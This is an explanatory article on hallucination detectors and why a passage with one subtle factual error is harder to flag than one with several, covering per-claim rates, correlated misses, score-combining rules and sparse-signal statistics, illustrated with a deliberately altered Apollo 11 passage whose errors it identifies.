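# Detecting One Subtle Factual Error in a Passage: Why It Is Harder Than Detecting Several, and What That Does to Benchmark Scores

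## Detecting a false claim somewhere in a passage

Language models write fluent text that is sometimes false, and researchers call the false parts hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a program, often itself a language model, that reads a text and reports whether anything in it is wrong. Developers use detectors to screen answers before users see them and to compare how often different models err. They test a detector on a benchmark, a fixed collection of texts, some with errors and some without, for which they already know the right verdict.

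A passage is the whole text that a detector has to judge, and a claim is one statement in it that someone could check on its own. The invented passage below is about the first crewed Moon landing and has a number after each of its 20 claims.

> Apollo 11 launched from Cape Kennedy (1) on 18 July 1969 (2). Neil Armstrong commanded the mission (3), Michael Collins piloted the command module (4) and Buzz Aldrin was the lunar module pilot (5). The command module was named Columbia (6) and the lunar module Eagle (7). Eagle landed in the Sea of Tranquility (8), with Armstrong flying part of the descent by hand (9). An estimated 650 million people watched him step onto the surface (10). Aldrin followed about 20 minutes later (11). President Nixon spoke to both men by telephone link (12). They collected lunar samples (13), walked up to 300 feet from Eagle (14) and left a silicon disk with messages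 from 73 countries (15). They stayed on the Moon for more than 21 hours (16). The crew splashed down in the Pacific Ocean (17) on 24 July 1969 (18), 13 miles from the recovery ship (19), USS Hornet (20).

Only claim 2 is false. Apollo 11 launched on 16 July, according to NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview*, which is also the source for the other 19 facts. A second version of the passage adds two more errors, saying that the disk carries messages from 93 countries and that the recovery ship is USS Yorktown.

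The correct verdict for both versions is that the passage contains an error. In the first version, a detector that judges 19 of the 20 claims correctly but misses the wrong launch date gets the passage wrong. In the second, it can miss the errors in the date and the ship and still get the passage right by catching the one about the disk. How much the additional errors help depends on how often the detector catches each one and whether it tends to miss them together.

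A detector can also reach the right verdict by accident. If it accepts the false date but wrongly rejects claim 14, its verdict of "contains an error" is correct, and a test that scores only verdicts gives it full marks. A test that also required localization, which means pointing to the words that are wrong, would expose the mistake.

### From reading to verdict

An end-to-end detector receives a whole passage, with no hint about which claim to check, and returns a verdict. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how systems that check long texts commonly split the text into units, retrieve evidence for each, and combine the judgments. Some detectors run these steps as separate programs. Others use one model, which must do the same work in a single reading.

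The detector first has to find the checkable claims. *HalluMeasure* (Akbar, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) defines a claim as the smallest unit of information that can be evaluated against a reference text, typically a subject, a predicate and perhaps an object. Its extractor turns three sentences about gadgets into ten claims. If an extractor reduces the opening of the Apollo passage to "Apollo 11 launched from Cape Kennedy" and drops the date, later steps cannot detect the error. Good extractors drop little, though. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found only 3 missing, plus 13 that a reader could not interpret without the surrounding text.

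Next comes evidence, and here the losses can be large. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had one small open model check the same 293 claims under two conditions. In one, the model searched small stores built from evidence that annotators had already picked out. In the other it searched the full collections, some twenty million passages in the case of Wikipedia. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. (For the claims that came from the web, the form of the evidence changed too, from annotators' answers to archived pages, so search may not account for the whole fall.)

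Even a successful search can return misleading evidence. According to NASA, Armstrong and Aldrin climbed into Eagle on 18 July to inspect it, so a search for the mission and the false date returns a genuine page containing both. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A search on the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the award year easy to misread.

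The detector then judges each claim against the evidence it has found. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search returned the sentence that refutes it, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but the model gave its verdict as "supported". An automatic consistency check found that no passage supported this verdict and changed it to "not enough information". In the small-store condition, the model had the full evidence for 33 of the 34 claims that the system wrongly labelled as lacking evidence.

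Some detectors rely on what the model remembers instead of searching. When Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check whole responses this way, it accepted 69% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42% on another. Their own system, a much smaller model they trained to search, still accepted 42% and 36%.

Last, a combining rule, such as taking the worst score or the average, turns the 20 judgments into one verdict. A detector that has caught the false date can still get the passage wrong at this step.

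### When someone hands over the claim

Much research on fact-checking tests only whether a detector can judge a given claim. A detector that receives the sentence "Apollo 11 launched on 18 July 1969" together with NASA's page on the mission only has to read carefully, which models do well. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of claims about court decisions, every model but one exceeded 90% accuracy when it received a single claim and the full opinion.

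Results on whole documents look quite different. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) had models look for errors in financial documents. On the English set OpenAI's GPT-5 found half of the errors, and 57% of what it reported was really wrong. Position mattered as well: models found errors near the end of a document most easily and errors in the middle least easily, a difficulty that cannot arise with a single claim. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words in Japanese newspaper articles without consulting outside sources. It scored 52% on errors that the researchers had put in and 16.9% on errors that the newspaper had printed and later corrected. (The score is F1, defined below.)

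The studies behind the 90 and 52 figures differ in subject, model, access to evidence and scoring, and marking the exact words is harder than giving a verdict, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure how much performance drops from working end to end. A comparison within one study is safer. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 models on splitting up complex claims, gathering evidence and justifying a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best accuracy on the final verdict, 66.5%, but came fourth overall, while DeepSeek-R1 came second overall with an accuracy of 55.1%. The ranking relied on judgments by other models, which matched those of human annotators in about three comparisons in four, so the exact order deserves little weight. Still, single-claim accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a detector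 for whole passages.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

To call claim 2 false, a checker must compare it with something. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material or instructions the model received. Suppose a model wrote the Apollo passage as a summary of an article that misprinted the launch date as 18 July. The summary is faithful to the article but gets the date wrong. If the model had changed the date to 16 July without saying so, it would have corrected the factual error but been unfaithful to the article.

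*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) requires first stating what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the real world) and which source takes precedence in a conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false against that reference. A verdict on a whole passage also assumes that one error is enough.

A source may also not mention a claim at all. If the article never names the recovery ship, "USS Hornet" is true but unsupported by the article. Akbar and colleagues class both absent and contradicted claims as unsupported. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim that cannot be evaluated against the reference as unknown, and would not automatically count it as a hallucination. The same passage could therefore have different error counts in two benchmarks. The choice also affects difficulty, since the models in *When Citations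 Mislead?* were better at recognising contradictions than missing support.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would narrow the term further to errors that a model states confidently, because these give the reader no cue to check. Only 35% of the recent papers in their audit defined it that way. The Apollo launch date is an error under any of these definitions, because NASA's page contradicts it and the passage states it without hedging.

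### Error count, error density and subtlety

The error count, written *k*, is the number of false or unsupported claims in a passage. Error density is that count divided by *n*, the total number of claims. The first Apollo version has an error count of 1 and a density of 1 in 20, or 5%; the second has a count of 3 and a density of 15%. Adding 40 true claims to the second version would lower its density to 5%, but a detector would still have three errors to find. A benchmark that publishes only the percentage of false claims doesn't show how many errors a passage contains.

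An individual error is subtle when it fits its context and readers can't tell it is false without checking the fact itself. If the passage had put the launch in July 1869, the count and density of errors would be the same, but almost any reader would notice. Subtlety also depends on the surrounding text. If the passage had mentioned that the mission lasted a little over eight days, a reader could have counted back from the splashdown on 24 July and caught the false date without looking anything up.

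An error's subtlety can greatly affect whether a model detects it. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models almost always noticed when a legal citation pointed to the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong place in it, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the errors in court opinions, depending on the model. So models may score low on passages with one error each because there is only one error to find, or because the benchmark's designers made those errors subtler.

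The Apollo date is an inserted error, put into a correct text on purpose to make a test item. A natural error is one that a model made unprompted while doing an ordinary task. Wrong dates are at least realistic to insert, since they made up 24 of the 234 newspaper corrections that Iwamoto and colleagues classified.

### The scores

A detector's per-claim detection rate, *d*, is the chance that it flags a given false claim, and its per-claim false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that it flags a given true one. A detector that flags 12 of 20 false claims and 4 of 200 true claims has a *d* of 60% and an *f* of 2%.

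Scores for whole passages need a separate count. Suppose a test has 100 passages, 20 with at least one error and 80 with none. The detector correctly flags 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 of the 80.

| Measure | Definition | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Passage recall | Share of passages containing an error that the detector flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Passage false-alarm rate | Share of error-free passages that the detector flags | 10 of 80, or 12.5% |
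| Precision | Share of flagged passages that really contain an error | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of passage recall and the share of error-free passages that the detector correctly passes | Average of 75% and 87.5%, or about 81% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: twice their product divided by their sum | About 67% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85% here. That sounds better than it is, because a detector that passed every text would score 80%. That detector's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. On one set of real-world claims, Pavlíček and colleagues report an accuracy of 65.0% and a balanced accuracy of 57.6%. Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of passages. If 80 passages had errors instead of 20, and the clean passages stayed the same, the original detector would flag 60 of the passages with errors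 and the same 10 clean ones. Its precision would rise from 60% to 86%, even though it had become no better at finding errors.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that give each passage a suspicion score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen passage with an error scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. If two passages with errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the passage with the error scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tester can compute AUROC without choosing a cut-off score, but anyone who deploys the detector still has to choose one.

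Recall, precision and F1 can also be calculated for individual claims, and "recall" in a paper may refer to either level if the paper doesn't specify which. The best version of Akbar and colleagues' detector had a recall of 85% on summaries containing an unsupported claim and 66% on the unsupported claims themselves. One likely reason for the gap is that a summary with several unsupported claims counts as detected if the detector catches any one of them.

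## Calculating the chance of detection from the number of errors

Suppose a detector judges each claim separately and flags a passage if any claim looks false. It fails to flag a faulty passage only if it misses every error. The easiest way to calculate the chance of a flag is therefore to subtract the chance of no flag from 1.

The first Apollo passage has one false claim and 19 true ones. The detector passes it only by accepting the false launch date and all 19 true claims. It accepts a false claim with probability 1 − *d* and a true one with probability 1 − *f*. If the judgments are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance of no flag is (1 − *d*) times (1 − *f*) to the 19th power. For *k* false claims among *n*, the chance of a flag is

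1 − (1 − d)^k × (1 − f)^(n − k)

Independence means that the verdict on one claim doesn't help predict the verdict on another. For example, a detector that missed the error in the launch date is no more likely than usual to miss the one about the ship. The formula also uses the same *d* for every false claim, which assumes that all errors are equally hard to detect.

Other fields use the same reasoning. Defence Research and Development Canada (2014) calculated the chance of spotting a target from the number of looks a searcher gets, and the looks are independent of one another under some of its search tactics. Veterinary testing is a closer match, because healthy animals can test positive. Faes, Aerts and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating herd prevalence on the basis of aggregate testing of animals*, treat a herd as infected if any animal tests positive. A herd then tests negative only if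 the test misses every sick animal and clears every healthy one.

The table applies the formula to passages of 20 claims and a detector with a *d* of 60% and an *f* of 2%.

| Errors in the passage | Detector catches a real error | Detector flags only true claims | Passages flagged in all | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 33.2% | 33.2% | – |
| 1 | 60.0% | 12.8% | 72.8% | 69.8% |
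| 2 | 84.0% | 4.9% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 1.9% | 95.5% | 81.1% |

The detector is the same in every row, yet its passage recall rises from 73% with one error to just over 95% with three. Balanced accuracy rises only half as much, from 70% to 81%, because half of it is the detector's accuracy on error-free passages, which doesn't change. Balanced accuracy can't exceed 83.4% while the detector wrongly flags a third of the error-free passages, however many errors the designers add to the others.

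The number of errors affects recall most for detectors of middling ability. With this false-alarm rate, the difference in recall between one error and three is largest, about 26 points, when *d* is around 43%. A detector that catches 95% of false claims already flags 97% of one-error passages, so it can gain at most 3 points. One that catches 10% of false claims flags 39% of one-error passages and 48% of three-error passages.

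Doubling the passage to 40 claims, with one error, also raises recall, from 73% to 82%, but only because the detector has more true claims to flag by accident. It flags 55% of clean passages, and balanced accuracy falls to 63%. Faes and colleagues found the same effect in a Belgian survey of bluetongue, a disease of cattle and sheep. The blood test was correctly negative for 99% of healthy animals, but with an average of 75 animals tested per herd, only 47% of healthy herds would have no positive results.

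### Flags raised for the wrong reason

In about 13% of one-error passages, the detector in the table accepts the false claim and flags only a true one, which still counts as a success. These accidental successes make up more than a sixth of its successes on one-error passages, but only about one in fifty on three-error passages. They therefore hide part of the difference between the two cases. From one error to three, recall rises by 23 points, but the share of passages in which the detector catches a real error rises by 34 points.

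The detector flags only the false claim in 41% of one-error passages. In another 19%, it flags the false claim and at least one true claim, so a user who corrected every flagged claim would also change something that was right.

Experiments that record which step was flagged show that many flags are in the wrong place. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had models monitor step-by-step solutions and name the first wrong step. On 107 solutions with an error, monitors that had not seen the correct answer named a step before the first error 15% of the time and a step after it 21% of the time. When monitors saw the answer, the share of solutions they missed fell from 38% to 17%, but the share they flagged after the first error rose to 35%. Some of these misplaced flags are understandable, since a later step can inherit an earlier mistake and neighbouring steps were often both defensible as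 the first error. Still, a score based only on whether the monitor flagged the solution would have shown a large improvement and hidden the late flags.

Requiring a model to locate the error removes most lucky successes, but not all. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had a model check answers against the wrong source, taken from another item of the same kind and length. The model flagged more text, and some of the additional flags landed on real errors by chance.

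Another check is to test each faulty passage alongside a corrected copy and give credit only if the detector flags the faulty passage and passes the corrected one. If the example detector judges the 19 shared claims the same way both times, it gets 40% of the pairs right. Flagging a shared true claim no longer helps, because the detector then wrongly flags the corrected copy too. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) scored 15 models this way on pairs of medical notes that differed by one sentence. Thirteen did worse than random guessing, which gets a quarter of the pairs right when the two kinds of note are equally common.

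When a model called both the faulty note and its corrected version faulty, the evidence it cited from the faulty note was usually the sentence containing the error. A localization test would have given the model full marks for that note. Such a model may flag a certain kind of sentence without being able to tell which version is true. Flagging both notes can still earn credit under F1. On an equal mix of faulty and correct notes, a model that calls every note faulty has an F1 of 67%, even though it gets no pair right.

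### The false-alarm budget

Few users would accept a detector that flags a third of all correct passages. To flag at most 5% of correct passages with 20 claims, a detector must keep *f* at or below the solution of 1 − (1 − *f*)^20 = 0.05, which is about 0.26%. That allows it to wrongly flag one true claim in 390, while the example detector wrongly flags one in 50.

Statisticians call this calculation the Šidák correction. Researchers who run many tests at once use it to limit the chance of even one false positive, as *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains. The same work describes the simpler and slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted overall chance of a false positive by the number of tests. Here that gives 5% divided by 20, or 0.25% per claim. The Bonferroni correction also holds when the judgments are not independent. With 40 claims instead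 of 20, either rule roughly halves the permitted rate per claim.

A developer can usually reach such a low rate by requiring stronger evidence before the detector flags a claim, but the detector will then catch fewer false claims. The size of this loss depends on how much the suspicion scores of true and false claims overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering *f* from 2% to 0.26% reduces a detector's *d* from 60% to 31%.

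| Setting | Recall, one error | Recall, three errors | Balanced accuracy, one error | Balanced accuracy, three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*f* = 2%, *d* = 60%) | 73% | 95% | 70% | 81% |
| Strict (*f* = 0.26%, *d* = 31%) | 34% | 69% | 65% | 82% |

The strict setting looks slightly better on passages with three errors but is clearly worse on passages with one, where it catches fewer than half as many as the lenient setting. A developer who chose the cut-off using three-error passages could therefore pick a setting that misses two out of three single errors.

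The bell curves are only an assumption, and a developer can sometimes improve the trade instead of moving along it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put errors into recent scientific papers and asked AI systems to review them. On astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 53% of the errors with either a short or a long set of instructions. With the short set, 19% of the problems it reported in the unaltered papers were clearly false; with the long set, 5% were. (These are shares of the reported problems, so they can't go into the formula as *f*.)

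### Errors that a detector misses together

The formula can badly overestimate the chance of detecting at least one of several errors if some passages are harder than others. Suppose the detector catches 90% of false claims in half the passages and 30% in the other half. Its average *d* is still 60%, so leaving false alarms aside, it flags 60% of one-error passages, as before. When a passage has three errors, the detector misses all three 0.1% of the time in the easy half and 34.3% of the time in the hard half. It therefore misses 17% of three-error passages overall, compared with 6% when *d* is 60% for every passage.

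This happens because hard errors occur together in the same passage. If the easy and hard errors were shuffled at random among the passages, the detector would again miss all three only 6% of the time, even though some errors would still be harder than others.

A correlation coefficient, written ρ, measures how strongly misses go together. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the detector always misses both errors or neither. If it misses each of two errors with probability *p*, it misses both with probability

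p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a more general version of this equation for two models judging the same claim, and the algebra is the same for one detector judging two claims. In the example with easy and hard passages, *p* is 40% and ρ is 0.375, so the detector misses both errors 25% of the time instead of 16%. The paper also gives the limits on how often two misses can coincide. When *p* is 40%, the chance of missing both errors can be anywhere from 0 to 40%. If we know only the per-claim detection rate, we can therefore say only that recall on two-error passages is between 60% and 100%.

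One reason a model may miss several errors in the same passage is that the subject is obscure. A model that relies on memory may have learned little about any claim in a passage on a minor astronomical survey, but a lot about every claim in one on a famous machine-learning method. Some of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues inserted misstated what a cited paper had found. Three models without access to the cited papers caught 17% of these errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. About a quarter of the difference arose because more of the machine-learning errors were easy to reject on general knowledge. The researchers attribute the rest to the models' better knowledge of machine learning. The detection rate of a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers varied much less, from 47% to 53%.

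These rates also allow a rough estimate of how much a difference in familiarity might matter. If half the passages came from each field, each passage contained three such errors, and misses were independent within each field, a detector with these rates would miss all three errors in 36% of passages. If every passage instead had the same average *d*, the figure would be 31%. This difference is much smaller than in the example with *d* at 90% and 30%.

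Errors can also depend on the same piece of evidence. The three errors in the second Apollo passage (the launch date, the number of countries and the ship) can all be checked on one NASA page. Suppose a detector finds that page 60% of the time and then catches every error, but otherwise catches none. Its *d* is 60%, yet three errors give it no better chance than one. If it also flags 2% of true claims at random, its recall is 72% with three errors and 73% with one, because the three-error version has two fewer true claims to flag by accident.

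The same applies when a passage repeats an error. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a memo on Home Depot in which OpenAI's Codex wrote, in three sections, that the company did not disclose its comparable sales growth. The figure, 0.8%, is in the earnings release. A checker that overlooks it there will probably accept all three statements.

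Data from the same study can be used to check whether errors are made independently, though not whether they are detected independently. Codex's memos averaged 63 claims, and company filings contradicted 1.77% of those claims. If the errors had fallen independently, about 68% of the memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, so the assumption was badly wrong for Codex, whose errors bunched together, about three to each affected memo. The assumption was roughly right for the other three systems, where it predicts 43% to 47% and Luo and colleagues observed 40% to 41%.

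Automatic math checkers' mistakes are strongly clustered by problem. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small model answer each of about 25,000 problems eight times and looked for answers that rule-based checkers graded wrongly. The correlation between mistakes on answers to the same problem was 0.53. It was close to zero for answers with units written as text and 0.69 for answers with square roots, so the form of an answer seems to affect whether the checker fails repeatedly. Xin calculates that, for estimating an average error rate, eight verdicts with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. That number can't be converted directly into a chance of catching at least one error. For that purpose, three errors in the example with easy and hard passages are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

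Xin also points out that a mix of easy and hard problems can produce such a correlation even if the mistakes on each problem are independent. Someone repairing a checker needs to know which explanation is right, but someone predicting passage recall does not, because under both explanations several errors raise the chance of detection less than the formula suggests.

Some items are hard for almost any model, so adding a second detector may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

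Zubeldia and colleagues tested independence most directly, by comparing how much the number of detected errors varied from paper to paper with the variation that independent detections would produce. The ratio averaged 1.04 across ten systems, where 1 means independence, so finding one error in a paper did little to predict whether a system would find another. However, they had only 15 papers for each field, and each altered copy contained four errors of different types: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one more general. Errors this varied seldom share a cause. The result supports using the formula when errors are unrelated, but it is weak evidence about cases such as three errors that all depend on one missing page.

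### When one error arouses suspicion of the rest

A reader who notices something odd may check everything else more carefully. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found signs of this in people who read a model's reasoning about moral questions. When the model's final verdict was wrong, they reported more errors in its reasoning, but they also reported errors in reasoning that had none. So suspicion can raise both *d* and *f*.

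If a detector flags a passage as soon as one claim looks false, suspicion often comes too late to change the verdict. Once the detector has flagged the launch date, catching the error about the ship as well improves only the per-claim score. Suspicion changes the verdict when several claims each look slightly odd and together prompt a closer check that none would have prompted alone. If three errors together raised *d* from 60% to 75%, the chance of missing all three would fall from 6.4% to 1.6%.

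At this level of *d*, suspicion can add at most 6.4 points to recall on three-error passages (again leaving false alarms aside), while shared misses can take away up to 34. Suspicion can help a weak detector much more. With a *d* of 30%, independent judgments would miss all three errors 34% of the time, so suspicion could add up to 34 points.

Real errors in a passage can make the detector more likely to flag other claims, including true ones. Flagging those true claims doesn't lower its score in this kind of test. The passage contains an error, so the verdict is right whichever claim triggered it, and the passage false-alarm rate counts only clean passages. The detector's balanced accuracy can therefore improve even if it becomes less able to tell which claims are false.

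A glaring error might also draw attention away from a subtle one. This would lower the per-claim detection rate but have little effect on a passage-level test, where the glaring error would probably trigger the flag anyway. Zubeldia and colleagues looked for this effect and found none they could measure. Systems detected 47% of errors when the worst of the other three errors in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Their data can't show whether the mere presence of other errors matters, because every altered copy had four errors. Putting each error in its own copy would have taken 12 copies per paper instead of three, which they did not have the resources to do.

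## How combining evidence can hide a single error

A detector that scores 20 claims separately has to combine the scores into one verdict, and this can hide a single low score. Suppose it gives each claim a support score from 0 to 1. In one passage, 19 true claims score 0.9 each and one false claim scores 0.1. In another, all 20 claims are true, but each scores 0.8 because the subject is obscure.

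| Combining rule | One false claim | All true, obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean (20th root of the product) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The passage with the error has a higher average reliability score than the other passage under the arithmetic mean, and a slightly higher one under the geometric mean. Low scores pull the harmonic mean down further, so ranking by it puts the two passages in the right order. Ranking by the lowest score does too.

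*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) compared rules like these for combining sentence scores. Taking the highest sentence score gave an F1 of 99% in one test, but it worked badly on answers that mixed true and false sentences, since one true sentence is enough to give the whole answer a high score. The harmonic mean did best on these mixed answers, with an F1 of 81%.

### What each design does with one bad claim

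The strictest detectors check each claim and judge the whole passage by the worst one. The detector in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) flags an answer if the source contradicts any claim or lacks the evidence for it, so true claims can't make up for a false one.

The detector in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) compares each claim in a response with the whole source and with its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. The claim's score is the highest probability that any piece supports it minus the highest probability that any piece contradicts it. If any claim scores zero or less, the detector flags the whole response. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the claim scores and flags the response if that is below 0.5. The detector is therefore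 stricter about contradictions than about invented details. A detail that the source never mentions scores close to zero, and if it scores 0.02 while 19 other claims score 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.74 and the response passes.

Results from Akbar and colleagues suggest that checking a summary claim by claim can catch more errors than scoring it as a whole. AlignScore, a small trained model, gave each summary a single score and caught 20% of those that contained an unsupported claim. RefChecker used AlignScore to check claims extracted from each summary and flagged the summary if any claim failed. It caught 75%, with higher precision. But the test used only 30 summaries, and the standard cut-off of 0.5 may have been too lenient for whole summaries. On a larger set of 1,600, the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 71% for AlignScore alone and 75% for the claim-based version.

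In the same study, checking claims one at a time with Claude 3 Sonnet took about 13 times as many prompt tokens (words or pieces of words) as listing them all in one prompt. With the full list, the model found the same share of unsupported claims, about two-thirds, but its precision on claims fell from 87% to 73%.

Other detectors use the probability that the model assigned to each token when generating the text, without identifying claims. Perplexity, a common summary of these probabilities, averages over the whole text and is higher when the tokens were less probable. A 200-token passage in which the wrong date is a single token with a probability of 5%, and every other token had a probability of 95%, has a perplexity of 1.068. An error-free passage in which every token had a probability of 93% has a perplexity of 1.075, so the detector would rate it as more suspicious.

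Keeping only the least probable token avoids this dilution, but it also flags rare names and words that the model splits in unusual ways. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise that averages over each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest pair. With Llama 2 7B on the SQuAD question set, the AUROC was 39% for perplexity (worse than guessing), 75% for the lowest token and 84% for the lowest pair. But on TriviaQA all three scored 82% or 83% with the same model, and on Natural Questions the lowest token beat the lowest pair for two of the four models. Each item in these sets is a single question, so the results don't show how the rules would handle one error among 20 claims. Because no model generated the inserted errors, a tester also has to run the altered text through a model to get the probabilities this kind of detector needs.

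A consistency check asks the model the same question several times and measures how well the new answers support each claim in the first one. If the model guessed the launch date of Apollo 11, it will probably give different dates, but if it has firmly learned the wrong date, it will repeat it. Qiao and colleagues point out that agreement between answers doesn't reveal such an error. No rule for combining the scores can detect it, because the false claim's score looks like all the others.

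A language model that judges the whole passage in one reading has no explicit rule for combining evidence. Developers can't set a cut-off for each claim, and they can't easily tell whether the model's verdict came from the worst claim or from a general impression. Oukelmoun and colleagues argue that the correct text around an isolated error obscures it. On three of four benchmarks, their claim-based detector beat its competitors, including a language model that read the whole response. All the language models were small and compressed to run on consumer hardware, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

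Span taggers, such as *SOPO* (2026), mark the words they classify as wrong. If a single mark is enough to flag the passage, the tagger in effect applies the worst-claim rule to words instead of claims, which gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Twenty noisy scores

The worst-claim rule looks clearly better in the first table because the true claims all have the same score. Real scores are noisy, so the worst of 20 true claims can look bad by chance.

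Suppose each claim gets a suspicion score. Scores for true claims are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for false claims have the same spread but a mean of 2, and the noise is independent across claims. Each rule below has a cut-off that flags 5% of error-free passages with 20 claims.

| The rule flags the passage if | 1 error | 3 errors | 5 errors | 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
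| The worst claim scores above 2.80 | 25% | 53% | 71% | 91% |
| The average score is above 0.37 | 12% | 38% | 72% | 99.8% |
| At least two claims score above 2.10 | 16% | 56% | 81% | 98% |

When each passage contains one error, the worst-claim rule flags twice as many passages as averaging does. When each contains ten, averaging misses about one passage in 400, while the worst-claim rule misses one in 11.

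Averaging the scores of 20 claims reduces the noise from 1 to 1/√20, or about 0.22. If a false claim scores 2 points higher than a true one, a single false claim raises the average by 2/20, or 0.1, which is less than half the remaining noise. Ten false claims raise it by 1, about four and a half times the noise, so a passage with that many errors is easy to detect.

The worst-claim rule uses only the highest score in a passage. Its cut-off must be 2.80 because the highest of 20 true claims exceeds that in 5% of passages. A false claim, which scores 2 on average, exceeds it 21% of the time. Each additional error has its own 21% chance of exceeding the cut-off, but the rule doesn't combine moderately high scores. A passage with ten claims at 2.5 would pass, even though a true claim scores that high less than once in a hundred times.

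The number of errors a passage must contain before averaging overtakes the worst-claim rule depends on how subtle the errors are. In the table, it is five. It would be two if false claims scored 1 on average, and seven if they scored 3. A developer who tested both rules on passages with ten errors each would therefore choose averaging, and the detector would catch half as many single errors as it would with the worst-claim rule.

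### The theory of sparse signals

Statisticians have studied this problem in a general form. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, consider *n* independent normal scores, of which a few may have a raised mean, and ask when a test can tell that any are raised. They write the number of raised scores as *n*^(1 − β), so a larger β means fewer of them, and the size of the shift as √(2*r* ln *n*). As *n* grows without limit, a test can separate the two cases almost perfectly if

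- *r* > β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- *r* > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

and no test can if *r* is below these values. When β is above 1/2, meaning fewer than about √*n* raised scores, a standard method that adds up the evidence from all the scores fails for shifts up to √(2 ln *n*). The highest score alone is as good as any test when β is at least 3/4, or up to about the fourth root of *n* raised scores. Between the two, tests that look only at the highest score need a larger shift than the best test does.

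For that middle range Donoho and Jin developed an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey called this second look at a whole set of results "higher criticism". The modern version compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance, and does so at every significance level α up to some limit:

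HC = max over α of √n × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

A high value means that more scores are suspicious than chance would explain, even if none is extreme. The rule in the table that requires two claims above 2.10 is a cruder test of the same kind, with a single threshold. It does better than the other two rules when a passage contains three or five errors.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same pattern in linear regression. A test that pools all the variables is close to optimal when many have an effect, and testing them one by one is optimal when very few do. Between these two cases, both can fail while a version of higher criticism succeeds.

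As in the general case, the best rule for a passage depends on how many errors there are and how strongly each one shows. Donoho and Jin also identify a range in which a test can detect that some scores are raised but can't identify which ones. Similarly, a detector could correctly report that a passage contains errors but be unable to locate them.

The theory's numbers do not carry over to a passage of 20 claims, because the theory describes very large *n*. Donoho and Jin ran their simulation with a million scores and leave open whether the theory describes small samples well. For three errors among 20 claims, β is about 0.63, and by the formula, any shift above 0.9 standard deviations is detectable. Yet even with a shift of 2, no rule in the table flags more than 56% of such passages. A single error corresponds to β = 1, just outside the range the theory covers.

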